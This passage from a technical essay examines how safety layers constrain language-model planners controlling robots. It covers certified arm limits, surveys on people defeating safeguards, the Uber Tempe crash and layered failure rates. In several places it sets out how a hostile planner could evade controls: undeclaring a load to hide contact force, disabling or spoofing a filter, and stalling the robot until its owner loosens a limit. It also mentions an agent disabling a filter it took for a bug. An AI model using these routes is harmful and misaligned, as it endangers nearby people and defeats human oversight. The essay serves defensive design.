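The guarantees described so far assume that the planner can only propose commands. They no longer hold if it can also edit the limits, shut down the program that enforces them or reach the motors by another route. A planner's access depends more on its connections than on its intelligence. Even a malicious VLA can't edit a file if it can only return a list of numbers, whereas a language model that writes and runs its own code can edit any file its account has permission to change.

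### Two channels and a stated failure rate

Makers of industrial robots run safety functions, such as speed limits, on dedicated processors that don't run the robot's programs. A typical design has two of these processors. Each receives its own measurement of every joint, calculates the speed and can cut the power by itself. The two also compare results many times a second. If one calculates 1.0 m/s and the other 1.4 m/s, at least one is wrong, and the robot stops because it can't determine which.

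ISO 13849, the main standard for safety functions in machinery, sorts designs into categories. In Category 3, no single fault can disable the function. The standard assigns a *performance level* from a to e based on the category, the reliability of the parts and the share of faults that the system's checks detect. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues), a guide from Germany's accident insurers, shows example circuits for each level. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, uses *safety integrity levels* (SIL) instead, and IEC 62061 applies these to machinery.

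The table combines failure rates listed by IDEC, a maker of industrial safety switches, and by the automation company Pilz in its *IEC 62061*. A failure counts as dangerous if it leaves the safety function unable to protect anyone. The last column converts the rates for a robot that runs day and night.

| Performance level | Integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to a dangerous failure |
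|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | SIL 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

A second channel protects only against failures that don't affect both channels. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each channel fails once in 100,000 hours and the other detects the failure within a second. If the failures were independent, both channels would fail within the same second less than once in ten trillion hours. But if 2% of failures have a cause that affects both channels, such as overheating or a bug in shared code, the function fails about once in 5 million hours. That rate falls within performance level d, and nearly all of it comes from the shared causes. A planner that could write to both channels would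 be another shared cause, and probably a much more frequent one than overheating.

Pilz lists the rates as limits on dangerous random hardware failures, so they also leave out deliberate changes. If somebody raises a speed limit to its maximum, the safety function still enforces the new limit at performance level d.

### The settings on one arm

Universal Robots' *UR3e User Manual* (2026) shows how a maker protects these settings. The UR3e, a small arm that lifts up to 3 kg, has 21 configurable safety functions, each built to performance level d and Category 3, with fewer than 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. For one arm running nonstop, that is at most a 0.16% chance per year that a given function fails. In a fleet of a million such arms, a given function could fail about every six hours. An ordinary planner seldom needs the function when it fails, but a hostile one could be pushing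 against the limit all the time.

The arm has a standard controller, which runs programs, and a safety controller, which monitors the limits. If the arm presses on someone harder than the force limit allows, the safety controller is meant to stop it. The standard controller then backs the arm off a little, but according to the manual, this movement isn't part of the safety function. The certification therefore covers stopping the arm but not releasing a trapped hand.

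| Setting | How to change it |
|---|---|
| Limits on joint position, joint speed, tool speed, force, momentum and power | Safety password, power-off and restart |
| Limits on stopping time and stopping distance | Safety password, power-off and restart |
| Safety planes and permitted tool directions | Safety password, power-off and restart |
| Position and size of the tool, as the safety functions treat them | Safety password, power-off and restart |
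| Mass and centre of gravity of the load | Any program |
| Target positions, and speeds within the limits | Any program |
| When the gripper opens and closes | Any program |

To change a setting in the first four rows, somebody enters the safety password on the arm's touchscreen, and the arm powers off. After the edit, the system restarts and displays the new values, which the person must confirm. The screen also shows a short code, calculated from the safety settings alone, that changes whenever those settings change. Universal Robots tells installers to have workers check this code before approaching the arm.

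A planner that only writes and runs ordinary programs can't complete this procedure, but the protection depends on the password staying secret. An owner who gives the planner access to a folder of maintenance notes, or lets it operate the arm's screen remotely, may also be giving it the password.

Breaking a limit on purpose doesn't help the planner either. A violation cuts the power and puts the arm into a recovery mode, where the position and direction limits no longer apply. But programs can't run in that mode, so a person has to move the arm back, at no more than 0.25 m/s.

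A hostile planner can still exploit weaknesses without changing any settings. The force limit is accurate to 25 N, so an arm set to 140 N might press with 165 N. The manual also warns that the arm can exert high forces at low speed despite the limit when it is almost fully stretched out or when the tool moves around close to the base. Parts of the arm other than the tool and elbow may also cross the safety planes. An installer who knows the job in advance can arrange it so that these weaknesses don't matter, but with a language-driven planner the installer doesn't know the job in advance.

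### A wrongly declared load or tool

The load is the only physical quantity in the table that any program may declare. Universal Robots advises users to update it whenever the arm picks something up or puts it down, because a wrong value can cause unnecessary stops. A wrong value could also hide a contact force. For example, an arm may estimate contact force from joint effort after subtracting the weight of the declared load. If the planner has declared the gripper empty while it holds a 3 kg pot, and the arm lowers the pot onto a hand on a worktop, the hand's upward push could cancel the pot's undeclared weight in the estimate.

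1. When the joints no longer carry any of the pot's weight, the hand bears all 29 N of it.
2. The joints are doing exactly what they would do with an empty gripper, so the estimated contact force is zero.
3. The arm pushes down until the estimate reaches a limit of 140 N. The hand then bears 169 N.

On the larger UR10e, which lifts up to 12.5 kg, the same false declaration would hide as much as 123 N. How far this applies to a given arm depends on whether its certified force limit uses the declared load. An installer should check this before letting a planner declare the load.

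The robot could check the declaration by weighing each object it lifts. The UR3e's force sensor is accurate to 3.5 N, the weight of about 360 g, so this check would detect an undeclared pot but could miss a kitchen knife.

A program can't change which tool the safety functions are set up for, but it can change what the gripper holds. The arm monitors speed, force and safety planes at the flange where the tool attaches and at up to two points that the installer defines. Suppose the installer has set up the arm for a gripper, and the planner picks up a knife whose tip is 20 cm to the side of the nearest monitored point. The tip can cross a safety plane by up to 20 cm before the monitored point reaches it. If the wrist turns at its top speed of 360° per second about an axis through that point, the tip moves at 1.26 m/s while the monitored point hardly moves.

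An installer can guard against this by lowering the speed limit for the wrist joints or by defining a larger tool. The manual allows a sphere with a radius of up to 30 cm. A sphere that size would contain the knife, but it would also keep the empty gripper 30 cm away from every plane, including one along the worktop.

### Filters on the planner's own computer

The safety filters for VLAs in the earlier sections are ordinary programs. Research groups often run them on the same computer as the planner, or on computers that accept each other's commands without checking. This is sound enough if the planner only returns motions, because the planner can then act on the filter only through the proposals the filter is built to handle.

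If the planner writes and runs code, it could shut down the filter, reduce the minimum distance from people from 0.5 m to zero, or open its own connection to the arm. These are ordinary computer operations, so a planner could also do one of them by mistake. For example, a coding model asked to find out why the robot keeps stopping might decide that the filter is a bug and disable it.

Moving the filter to a separate small computer, and setting the arm to accept commands only from that computer, would close all three routes. The filter needs little enough computation for this, but the recognition models that locate obstacles need far more, so designers are likely to leave them on the large computer with the planner. A planner that can alter files on the large computer then couldn't change the filter's rule, but it could still give the filter false data showing nobody in the room.

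If the arm is certified, a planner that defeats the filter is still bound by the arm's own speed and force limits. Many research robots and most consumer robots have no such second layer.

### Legged robots with open interfaces

On consumer legged robots, the planner can bypass the safety features more easily. On Unitree's Go2, it can switch off obstacle avoidance without a password or a restart, as it did in the RoboPAIR attacks. For some versions, Unitree's developer kit also lets outside programs set the position, speed and torque of each motor. A planner with that access also bypasses Unitree's walking and balance software, and the robot is then limited mostly by its weight and the strength of its motors.

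A fixed list of commands, like the one that limits the Gemini model on Boston Dynamics' Spot, keeps the planner from controlling the motors directly, but somebody has to check that none of the commands switches off a safety feature.

The table compares the three cases.

| What a hostile planner might try | Certified arm with locked settings | Filter on the planner's computer | Legged robot with open commands |
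|---|---|---|---|
| Loosen or switch off a limit | Not with an ordinary program | Yes, if it can run code | Yes, where a command allows it |
| Send motions around the safety layer | No, the safety controller monitors the joints themselves | Yes, if the robot accepts its commands directly | Yes, where the maker permits direct motor control |
| Declare a false load | Yes | Yes | Rarely matters |
| Choose whom to approach | Yes | Yes | Yes |

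### Attacks on robots and safety systems

The entries for the certified arm assume that nobody has broken into its controller. In 2017, researchers at the Politecnico di Milano and the security company Trend Micro tested that assumption on an industrial robot from a major manufacturer. *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, by Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, reports that they could remotely take full control of the robot's controlling computers. They consider the robot representative because most industrial robots have a similar architecture. *Breaking the Laws of Robotics* (2017), a conference talk on the work, lists what an attacker could do, including altering products, stealing secrets, damaging the robot and injuring people.

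Quarta and colleagues also found 28 industrial robots exposed directly to the internet. In their survey of people who work with robots, 76% of the 20 respondents had never had a professional security assessment and more than half didn't consider a cyberattack realistic, though 20 answers are too few for precise percentages. More important for language-driven robots, the researchers noted that makers were moving safety functions from fixed wiring into more flexible software, so a successful attack on that software could now endanger people.

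In the same year, malware later named Triton got into the certified safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, which were meant to shut the plant down in an emergency. The controllers' redundant processors failed a check against each other, as they would have after a hardware fault, and this shut the plant down. Nobody was hurt. But the attackers had reached a system that was supposed to be separate, and the check might have passed if they had changed every processor in the same way.

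Consumer robots have had more basic flaws. In 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw in several Unitree models, including the Go2 and the G1 humanoid, that let someone nearby take full control of the robot's computer. An attack using it could spread from one robot to the next. In 2024, strangers took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American homes and shouted abuse through the speakers.

People carried out these attacks, but in 2026 software agents also reached systems outside the environments their developers had assigned them. A designer therefore can't assume that a planner will stay within its own part of the robot just because it is supposed to.

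Research on humanoids hasn't caught up with this problem. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity or standards. Physical safety and cybersecurity are hard to separate when a robot's force limit is a number stored in a file.

### Rules on tampering

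ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the third edition of ISO 10218-1, covers industrial robots themselves, while the installation standard, ISO 10218-2, covers their use. IDEC notes that the new edition has a cybersecurity clause (5.2.16) and a binding annex on how reliable each safety function must be. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the 2011 edition required only a few safety functions and the new one requires more than 20. The Robot Report says the cybersecurity requirements apply only as far as they bear on the robot's safety. They would therefore cover a break-in that changes a force limit but not one that steals production data.

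According to ANSI, the American standards body, the 2025 edition also says that a robot should have a selector for manual and automatic operation that locks in each position, such as a key switch, or an equivalent such as an access code. On the UR3e, software on the network can request a change of mode unless the installer gives that choice to an external safety controller, which disables every other source.

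Universal Robots' declaration for the UR3e, signed in December 2025, still refers to the 2011 edition. But the arm's manual has a cybersecurity chapter that tells owners to connect only trusted devices to the robot's network and to allow no incoming connections from neighbouring networks. It also acknowledges that some of the arm's communication interfaces can't verify who is sending a command. A planner that takes instructions from strangers or reads signs through a camera is hard to call a trusted device, even if the owner installed it.

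Universal Robots signed that declaration under the EU's Machinery Directive, which Regulation 2023/1230 will replace on 20 January 2027. The new regulation requires makers to protect safety-relevant software and data against accidental and deliberate corruption, and to build control systems that withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard. It also prohibits machine-generated changes to the limits of safety functions, including changes made during learning, if they could create a hazard.

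The rule about changes by the machine fits a planner with a wrong goal better than the rule about third parties does, because the owner installed the planner and gave it its access. It is less clear which rule fits a jailbreak, because a third party causes the harm but does so only through the kind of conversation the robot was built to have.

### How much the planner and the safety layer should share

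This favours a narrow link between the planner and the safety layer, because a hostile planner could falsify anything that crosses it. The UR3e arm has such a link, called PROFIsafe, for external safety controllers. A message to the arm can carry only seven signals: an emergency stop, two kinds of protective stop with a reset for each, a switch between normal and reduced limits, and the choice of operating mode. None of them can raise a limit above the value the installer has set.

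A link like this can't carry the information that the gripper holds boiling water. Amit Goel, who leads robotics at the chip designer Nvidia, says in Mint that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" of a humanoid must communicate often and "with much higher context". He was describing a system that Nvidia had announced for running both together. The system interprets sensor data about possible hazards, stops the robot when conditions are unsafe and lets it continue when they are safe.

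Goel's argument is strong in cases that the narrow design handles crudely. A scanner that stops the robot whenever anybody comes within two metres also stops it for a person behind a glass door, and the system needs context to distinguish that person from one the robot could reach. But the narrow design is independent because it doesn't use that context, and Goel doesn't explain in his remarks what prevents an error on the functional side from spreading to the safety side.

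One way to reconcile the two is to let information from the planner tighten the limits but never loosen them. If the planner reports that the robot is carrying a kettle, the safety layer lowers the speed limit and keeps the gripper away from people's laps. If a hostile planner concealed the kettle, the ordinary limits would still apply, but the scheme wouldn't protect anyone from it. A false report of a kettle would only slow the robot down, though false reports could still do harm on a robot for which stopping is dangerous.

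Under this scheme, only sensors that the planner can't influence may loosen a limit. The UR3e already allows a simple version of this, in which an installer connects a certified laser scanner that switches the arm to its reduced limits when somebody approaches and back to normal when they leave. The switch takes up to half a second. If a person walking at 1.4 m/s and a tool moving at 1 m/s are heading towards each other, the gap shrinks by 1.2 m in that time, so the scanner has to cover at least that much extra floor.

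A scanner measures distance but can't recognise a glass door or a child. The American company Fort Robotics combines information from several sources, including devices mounted in the workspace. Its chief executive, Samuel Reeves, told Mint that the robot should receive a person's location and pose in a form trustworthy enough for safety decisions.

Engineers have difficulty establishing how much to trust a learned detector. They can calculate the failure rate of a relay or a processor from the reliability of its parts, but a neural network can miss a person while all its hardware works, so they have to measure its errors by testing. To show with 95% confidence that the detector fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, the upper limit for performance level d, the maker would need about 3 million hours of testing without a dangerous failure. A thousand robots running day and night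 would take about four months to complete those hours, and the maker would have to start again after each retraining.

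## Why people disable or loosen safety layers

A safety password can prevent a planner from changing an arm's speed limit, but the owner knows the password and can raise the limit if the arm stops too often. Safety engineers call this *defeat*, which means making a safety device ineffective. Most of the evidence comes from factories, which had this problem long before robots used language models.

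### What German safety experts reported

*Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) is a study of German metalworking firms, done for the country's accident insurers. It used two questionnaires, one on general opinions and one on particular machines.

In the DGUV survey, 940 people, about two thirds of them inspectors or safety professionals, estimated what percentage of the protective devices on machines people had permanently or temporarily defeated. The average estimate was just under 37%. Safety specialists employed by the firms put it lower, at just under a third. The questionnaire asked for the percentage "in your opinion", but later accounts often repeat the 37% as a measurement. For example, *Machine safety* (2012), published by KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety in standards work, says the study "has shown" the figure.

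For the second questionnaire, inspectors examined 202 machines on which they had found a defeated safety device or staff had pointed one out. According to the full report, available from DGUV, this method is more likely to find visible tampering than changes in software. This bias matters for robots because many of their limits are numbers in a settings file.

Defeating a device took 12 minutes on average, and about three quarters of the cases needed no specially made or purchased tool. Often somebody had unscrewed the gate-mounted part of a switch and left it plugged into the other half, so the machine registered a closed gate. The machines weren't especially old, since 58% dated from 1995 or later. There had been 27 accidents and 13 near misses on them, though the defeated devices did not necessarily cause all of these.

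In the first questionnaire, saving time made up 22% of the reasons given for defeating safety devices, pressure to perform 14% and higher output 7%. The inspections found a reason that is harder to blame on the workers, because 30% to 40% of the machines where people had defeated a device for automatic running or setup offered no safe way to do the job with the device working.

In more than two thirds of the cases where people had defeated a safety device for a particular operating state, they didn't restore it for automatic running. Operators rated the resulting danger at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 6, while inspectors rated it at 4.2. The researchers attribute the gap to operators' experience, since someone who has worked a thousand times without an accident starts to believe that accidents never happen.

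DGUV's follow-up, *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, used 839 responses collected between 2020 and 2022. On average, respondents estimated that people had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, temporarily on 17.2% and permanently on 10%. This doesn't show a fall from the earlier 37%, because the new question asked about machines instead of devices and covered many industries. In wood and metal processing, the estimate was 39.6%. More than half of the respondents nevertheless believed that defeating safeguards had become less common over the past ten years.

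The new survey reached people through trade fairs, journals and social media, so those who cared about the subject were probably more likely to answer. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) reports an estimate, from the same survey, that about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany result from defeated devices.

Half of the respondents knew of a case in which a manager was aware that a safeguard had been defeated. Where managers tolerated this, respondents estimated that 33% of machines had defeated safeguards, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, and 36.8% of respondents reported an accident, compared with 17.9%. Some of this difference may arise because people who notice more defeated safeguards also notice more managers tolerating them.

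Neither survey gives separate figures for robots, but the later one compares types of safeguard. In it, 45.4% of respondents said people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards such as gates, and 14.9% said this of devices such as light barriers. DGUV's explanation is that workers find these devices less of a hindrance. People should therefore be less likely to defeat a scanner that detects them and slows the robot than a gate around the robot, provided the robot doesn't slow down too often.

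### Assessing the incentive under ISO 14119

ISO 14119 is the international standard for interlocks on guards, such as the switch that stops a machine when somebody opens its gate. It requires designers to consider whether people would have a reason to defeat the interlock, and to remove that reason by design where possible. If a reason remains, they must make the interlock harder to defeat. DGUV publishes a matrix for assessing whether people have such a reason.

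1. The designer lists the tasks that people do on the machine, including fault-finding and cleaning.
2. For each task and operating mode, the designer checks whether somebody can do the task with the interlock working.
3. The designer rates what a worker would gain without the interlock, such as speed, a better view or fewer interruptions.
4. If the gain is large, the designer changes the machine and repeats the assessment.

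Suppose a robot arm in a fenced cell keeps dropping parts, but only at full speed, and a worker has to find out why.

| Operating mode | Can the worker find the fault with the interlock working? | What the worker gains by defeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic, gate closed | No, the fence hides the gripper | A view of the fault |
| Setup, gate open, arm limited to 0.25 m/s | No, the arm doesn't drop parts at that speed | A view of the fault at full speed |
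| Automatic, gate closed, with a camera added near the gripper | Yes | Very little |

In the first two rows, the worker has a strong incentive to defeat the interlock because the job can't be done otherwise. A stronger switch would not help the worker find the fault, so the incentive would remain. An inexpensive camera would remove most of the reason to defeat the interlock. Respondents to the later survey also linked defeat most often with fault-finding (63.3%), followed by setting up (52.1%) and repair (51.1%).

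If people still have a reason to bypass an interlock, the designer can use a coded switch that responds only to its own matching actuator, mount the switch out of reach, or have the controller raise an alarm if the gate never seems to open. EN 1088, the European standard that ISO 14119 replaced, required interlocks that people could not bypass with everyday objects such as coins, keys or screws.

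ISO 14119 doesn't cover software limits on a robot's speed or its distance from people, but its questions about why people might bypass a safeguard apply to those limits too. These questions are harder to answer for a language-driven robot because nobody can list its tasks in advance. An owner might ask the robot to bring tea down a narrow hallway and discover that it stops whenever the dog walks past. The assessment would therefore have to continue after the sale, for instance by recording which tasks the safety layer interrupts most often and assuming the owner is likely to loosen it for those tasks.

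### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had two forms of protection that could have reduced the speed of the impact, but one was switched off and the other was programmed to wait. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data.

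Uber's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was going about 44 mph. It classified her alternately as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

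The system determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such an emergency, while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. The company told investigators it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

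After that second, the software allowed hard braking only if it could still prevent the crash. By then it couldn't, so the system sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Based on its recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the woman when the delay began. Police determined that it could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, which would have stopped it in roughly 21 m, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up. But the software also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 m/s² per second, so without the delay the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Uber's engineers had chosen both the delay and the limit, which made the ride smoother but reduced protection in an emergency.

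The Volvo's own emergency braking, a separate layer, worked when a person drove but switched off automatically whenever Uber's system took over. The reason was possible conflict between the two systems rather than false alarms. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that the systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

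Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's path. The car avoided her in 17 of them, mostly by slowing enough for her to get clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed its sensors worked perfectly, so the true benefit might have been smaller.

With the factory braking off, the operator was the main protection in an emergency. Uber had gone from two operators per car to one a few months before the crash. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

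After the crash, Uber made the Volvo systems available during automated driving and changed its own software to brake as hard as it was allowed to, even when braking could only soften a collision. Engineers could therefore solve the technical conflict between the two systems.

### What a wider margin costs

Uber's one-second delay reduced false alarms but also delayed the response to real hazards. Any filter that relies on imperfect sensors involves a similar tradeoff. The wheeled robot in the earlier example drives at 1 m/s and has to start braking 0.75 m from a person. Suppose the error in its distance readings has a standard deviation of 10 cm, and 200 people a day pass harmlessly 1 m away. The designer can add a margin so that the robot brakes earlier.

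| Typical sensor error | Extra margin | Chance that one reading misses a person at 0.75 m | False stops a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | None | 50% | 1 |
| 10 cm | 10 cm | 16% | 13 |
| 10 cm | 20 cm | 2.3% | 62 |
| 10 cm | 30 cm | 0.1% | 138 |
| 5 cm | 10 cm | 2.3% | Fewer than 1 |

This counts one reading per person. A real filter takes many readings a second, which gives it more chances both to detect a person and to stop for no reason. Still, with the same sensor, every gain in protection brings more false stops. An owner who gets 62 of them a day will be tempted to cut the margin to 10 cm, and a single reading will then miss a person about seven times as often. A sensor with half the error allows the smaller margin without the extra misses.

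False stops can also injure people, for example when a driver runs into a car that braked unnecessarily. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't report how many of these followed unnecessary braking, and drivers rear-end ordinary cars too. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into unexpected braking in an estimated 416,000 Teslas after receiving 354 complaints from drivers in nine months. The complaints don't show how often this happens, because most drivers never file one and some who do may be mistaken about the cause.

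The main drawback of limiting a robot's contact force is that the robot works more slowly. Suppose an arm carries a part one metre, returns for the next, and spends two seconds per cycle gripping and releasing. Ignoring acceleration, a cycle takes 4 seconds at 1 m/s. It takes 5.7 seconds at 0.54 m/s, the speed the contact formula allowed for the chest in the earlier example, and 9.7 seconds at 0.26 m/s, the speed for a trapped hand. Slowing from 1 m/s to 0.26 m/s cuts output from 900 parts an hour to about 370. A manager who raises the limit gets the extra parts every hour, but the injury that the limit prevents may never happen on that manager's shift.

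A wide margin can also stop a robot altogether. In a hallway 1.5 m wide, a robot 0.6 m wide and a person who takes up 0.5 m leave 0.4 m between them. If the filter requires 0.5 m, the robot can't pass, and if the person is waiting for it to go first, neither moves. Reducing the margin to 0.3 m lets the robot pass. But if the robot has only one setting for the whole house, the smaller margin also lets it come closer to a toddler in the kitchen.

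The choice of planner affects how tempted owners are to loosen the safety layer. The ROSClaw tests showed that some planners propose unsafe actions far more often than others, so an owner who installs a new one may get many more interruptions and blame the safety layer. A hostile planner can't edit a protected limit, but it could deliberately keep proposing motions that the layer blocks until the robot seems useless, and then tell the owner which setting to change. This would only require a planner that can talk to the owner, and the experiments on jailbroken robots described earlier didn't test it.

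### Allegations against a humanoid maker

Makers can weaken a safety layer before anyone buys the robot. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American humanoid maker Figure AI, accuses the company of doing so. He sued it in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He claims that Figure dismissed several of his proposals because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly, and that it fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives.

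Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Gruendel alleges he warned Figure's chief executive that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had cut a quarter-inch gash into a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction. He also says Figure "gutted" a safety plan he had presented to prospective investors, in the same month it closed a large funding round.

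Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a blog post about the complaint, describes allegations that Figure dropped a certification for the emergency stop and that it removed a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked. If the second is true, the removal had nothing to do with false stops or lost time, and an assessment of the kind in ISO 14119 would probably have missed the motive.

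Figure denies the allegations, saying it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and will discredit his claims in court. These accounts date from the days after the filing, before any court had ruled on the claims, so they are not evidence of how Figure's robots are built.

### Keeping the limits in place

Reducing false stops looks like the best remedy, because it removes the reason people defeat safeguards. Hofmann (2022) argues in *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, an article written with the German insurers, that people mostly defeat safeguards because of deficiencies in a machine's protective concept. Respondents to the later DGUV survey agreed to some extent, with 72.4% choosing intelligent safeguards, such as cameras that can distinguish people from machinery, when asked what helps prevent defeat.

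Better sensors reduce false stops safely because they supply more accurate information, as in the last row of the table above. Adding a delay, as Uber did, or using a smaller margin is unsafe because it reduces false stops by making the layer ignore some of its information. Developers can report the same drop in false stops either way, so anyone judging the improvement also needs to know how many real hazards the layer now misses. Smarter cameras also have the problem described in the previous section, that learned detectors are hard to certify.

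Tamper-resistant designs work best against casual changes. If defeating a typical device in 2006 took 12 minutes and no special tools, a password and a forced restart, like those on the UR3e, would deter some people. Such measures do little against somebody who is entitled to make the change, and they can fail if the manufacturer helps people get around them. In the 2006 sample, the manufacturer's service staff had shown people how to defeat the device in 19 cases, and in ten cases the machine had come with a means of doing so, such as a code or key.

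Temporary loosening deserves more attention. Since most people in the 2006 sample didn't restore a device after the job, a robot could let its owner loosen a limit for ten minutes, then restore the old value itself. The owner could get the tea down the hallway without leaving the limit loose around the toddler. The robot would have to stop before tightening the limit, since a sudden change mid-motion could leave it outside its safe set.

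A log of changes records who loosened a limit, when and by how much. It would expose the software changes that inspectors probably missed in 2006, and help investigators after an accident. Whether it prevents anything depends on who reads it. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators, but the NTSB found that the company rarely checked whether they were watching the road. In the German firms, managers often already knew about the defeated devices. A log sent only to the person who made the change, or to a manager who wanted it, would probably have little effect. Sending it to the robot's maker or an insurer would work better, but a household robot's log could reveal a lot about the household.

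Outside approval is the strongest of these measures and also the most burdensome. A robot could accept tighter limits at any time but require a code from an independent inspector to loosen them beyond a set range. Under such a rule, Uber's engineers would have needed someone else's approval to leave the factory braking off. After the crash, the NTSB recommended that Arizona require developers to apply before testing automated cars and have a group of experts evaluate each application. The state had no such process at the time.

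Whoever approves a looser limit must not profit from it. If Gruendel's allegations are true, requiring a code from the maker would have protected nobody, because the maker itself was lowering the standard. Approval also has to be quick. If owners must wait three weeks for a narrower margin in one hallway, they will look for a way around the limit, and on a robot with open motor commands they will find one. Respondents to the later German survey estimated that safeguards were defeated on 37.1% of machines in small firms and 23.1% in large ones. Small firms also have the fewest people to handle an application, and households have nobody. Approval is therefore easiest to justify for the few limits that prevent the worst injuries, such as the top speed near people and the emergency stop, with owners free to adjust the rest within a range the maker has tested.

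## What the layers achieve together

A robot can injure someone even if nobody has loosened its safety layers, because those layers stop only some kinds of harm. Kim and colleagues therefore hold that low-level enforcement remains necessary but is not sufficient on its own. The tests described so far leave little doubt that it is not sufficient. Whether it is necessary depends on how much a motion limit adds once the planner and a guardrail have already rejected most harmful requests.

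### A calculation with three layers

The numbers here are an illustration, not a forecast. The 77% is the share of dangerous tasks that HazardArena's judge caught, and three in seven is the share of RoboPAIR's robot tasks that break a motion limit. The other two rates are invented. Suppose a robot receives 1,000 harmful requests, all of which it can physically carry out.

1. The planner refuses 90% of them, which leaves 100.
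2. A guardrail catches 77% of those, which leaves 23.
3. About 10 of the 23 would break a limit on motion, and the filter stops 99% of these. The other 13 break no limit, so the filter passes them.

About 1.3% of the requests end in harm, compared with 2.3% without the filter. In general, the share that gets through is

(1 − *p*)(1 − *g*)(1 − *sf*)

where *p* is the planner's refusal rate, *g* the guardrail's catch rate, *s* the share of harms that break a limit and *f* the filter's success rate on those.

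The share *s* limits the filter's contribution, so when *s* is three in seven, even a perfect filter removes only 43% of what reaches it. Raising *f* from 99% to 100% lowers the total only from 1.32% to 1.31%, while halving the guardrail's misses would lower it to 0.66%.

Two of the assumptions probably overstate the filter's benefit. The filters tested beneath VLAs cut collisions with still obstacles by about two thirds, not the assumed 99%, and at that rate 1.6% of the requests would end in harm. The language layers also tend to catch the same blatant violence that the filter catches. If the planner refuses 95% of requests that would break a limit and 86% of the others, it still refuses about 90% overall, but fewer violent requests reach the filter. About 1.8% of all requests would then end in harm, even with the filter working 99% of the time.

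The filter looks much more valuable against repeated attempts. If each attempt has an independent 2.3% chance of getting past the two language layers, an attacker seeking a harm that breaks no limit has even odds of success after about 30 attempts. If the harm does break a limit, the filter cuts the chance per attempt to 0.023%, and even odds take about 3,000 attempts. Real attackers would need fewer, since programs like RoboPAIR learn from each refusal, and a planner that found a weak spot in the filter could use it again.

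### Failures with a common cause

Multiplying the layers' failure rates is valid only if the layers fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates this with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add no protection.

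Engineers call an event that defeats several layers at once a common-cause failure. The table applies the idea to the robot in the illustration.

| Situation | Gets past the planner | Gets past the guardrail | Ends in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layers fail independently | 10% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| The same, without a filter | 10% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| The guardrail misses everything the planner accepts | 10% | 10% | 5.8% |
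| One attack defeats both language layers | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| The same attack, used only for harms that break no limit | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The filter prevents about 10 harms per 1,000 requests when the language layers work, and about 424 when one attack defeats both of them. It is therefore mainly useful when the other layers fail together, though an attacker who knows about the filter can choose harms that it doesn't cover.

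How likely such a joint failure is depends on how alike the two language layers are. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the researchers ran groups of AI agents that bet on the answers to questions. Errors of agents built on the same model correlated at 0.68. When forecasts are averaged, *N* forecasters whose errors correlate at *ρ* are worth

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

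independent ones. Ten copies of one model come to about 1.4 forecasters, and no number of further copies would bring the figure to 1.5. A market of ten such agents answered 67.6% of the questions correctly, no better than the 70.2% of a single agent working alone.

Using a guardrail model from a different company than the planner's may not help much, because the two models may make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These correlations overstate the models' shared blind spots, because each error is the gap between a forecast and what happened. If two forecasters both gave a 30% chance to an event that then occurred, they would have identical errors even if neither had overlooked anything.

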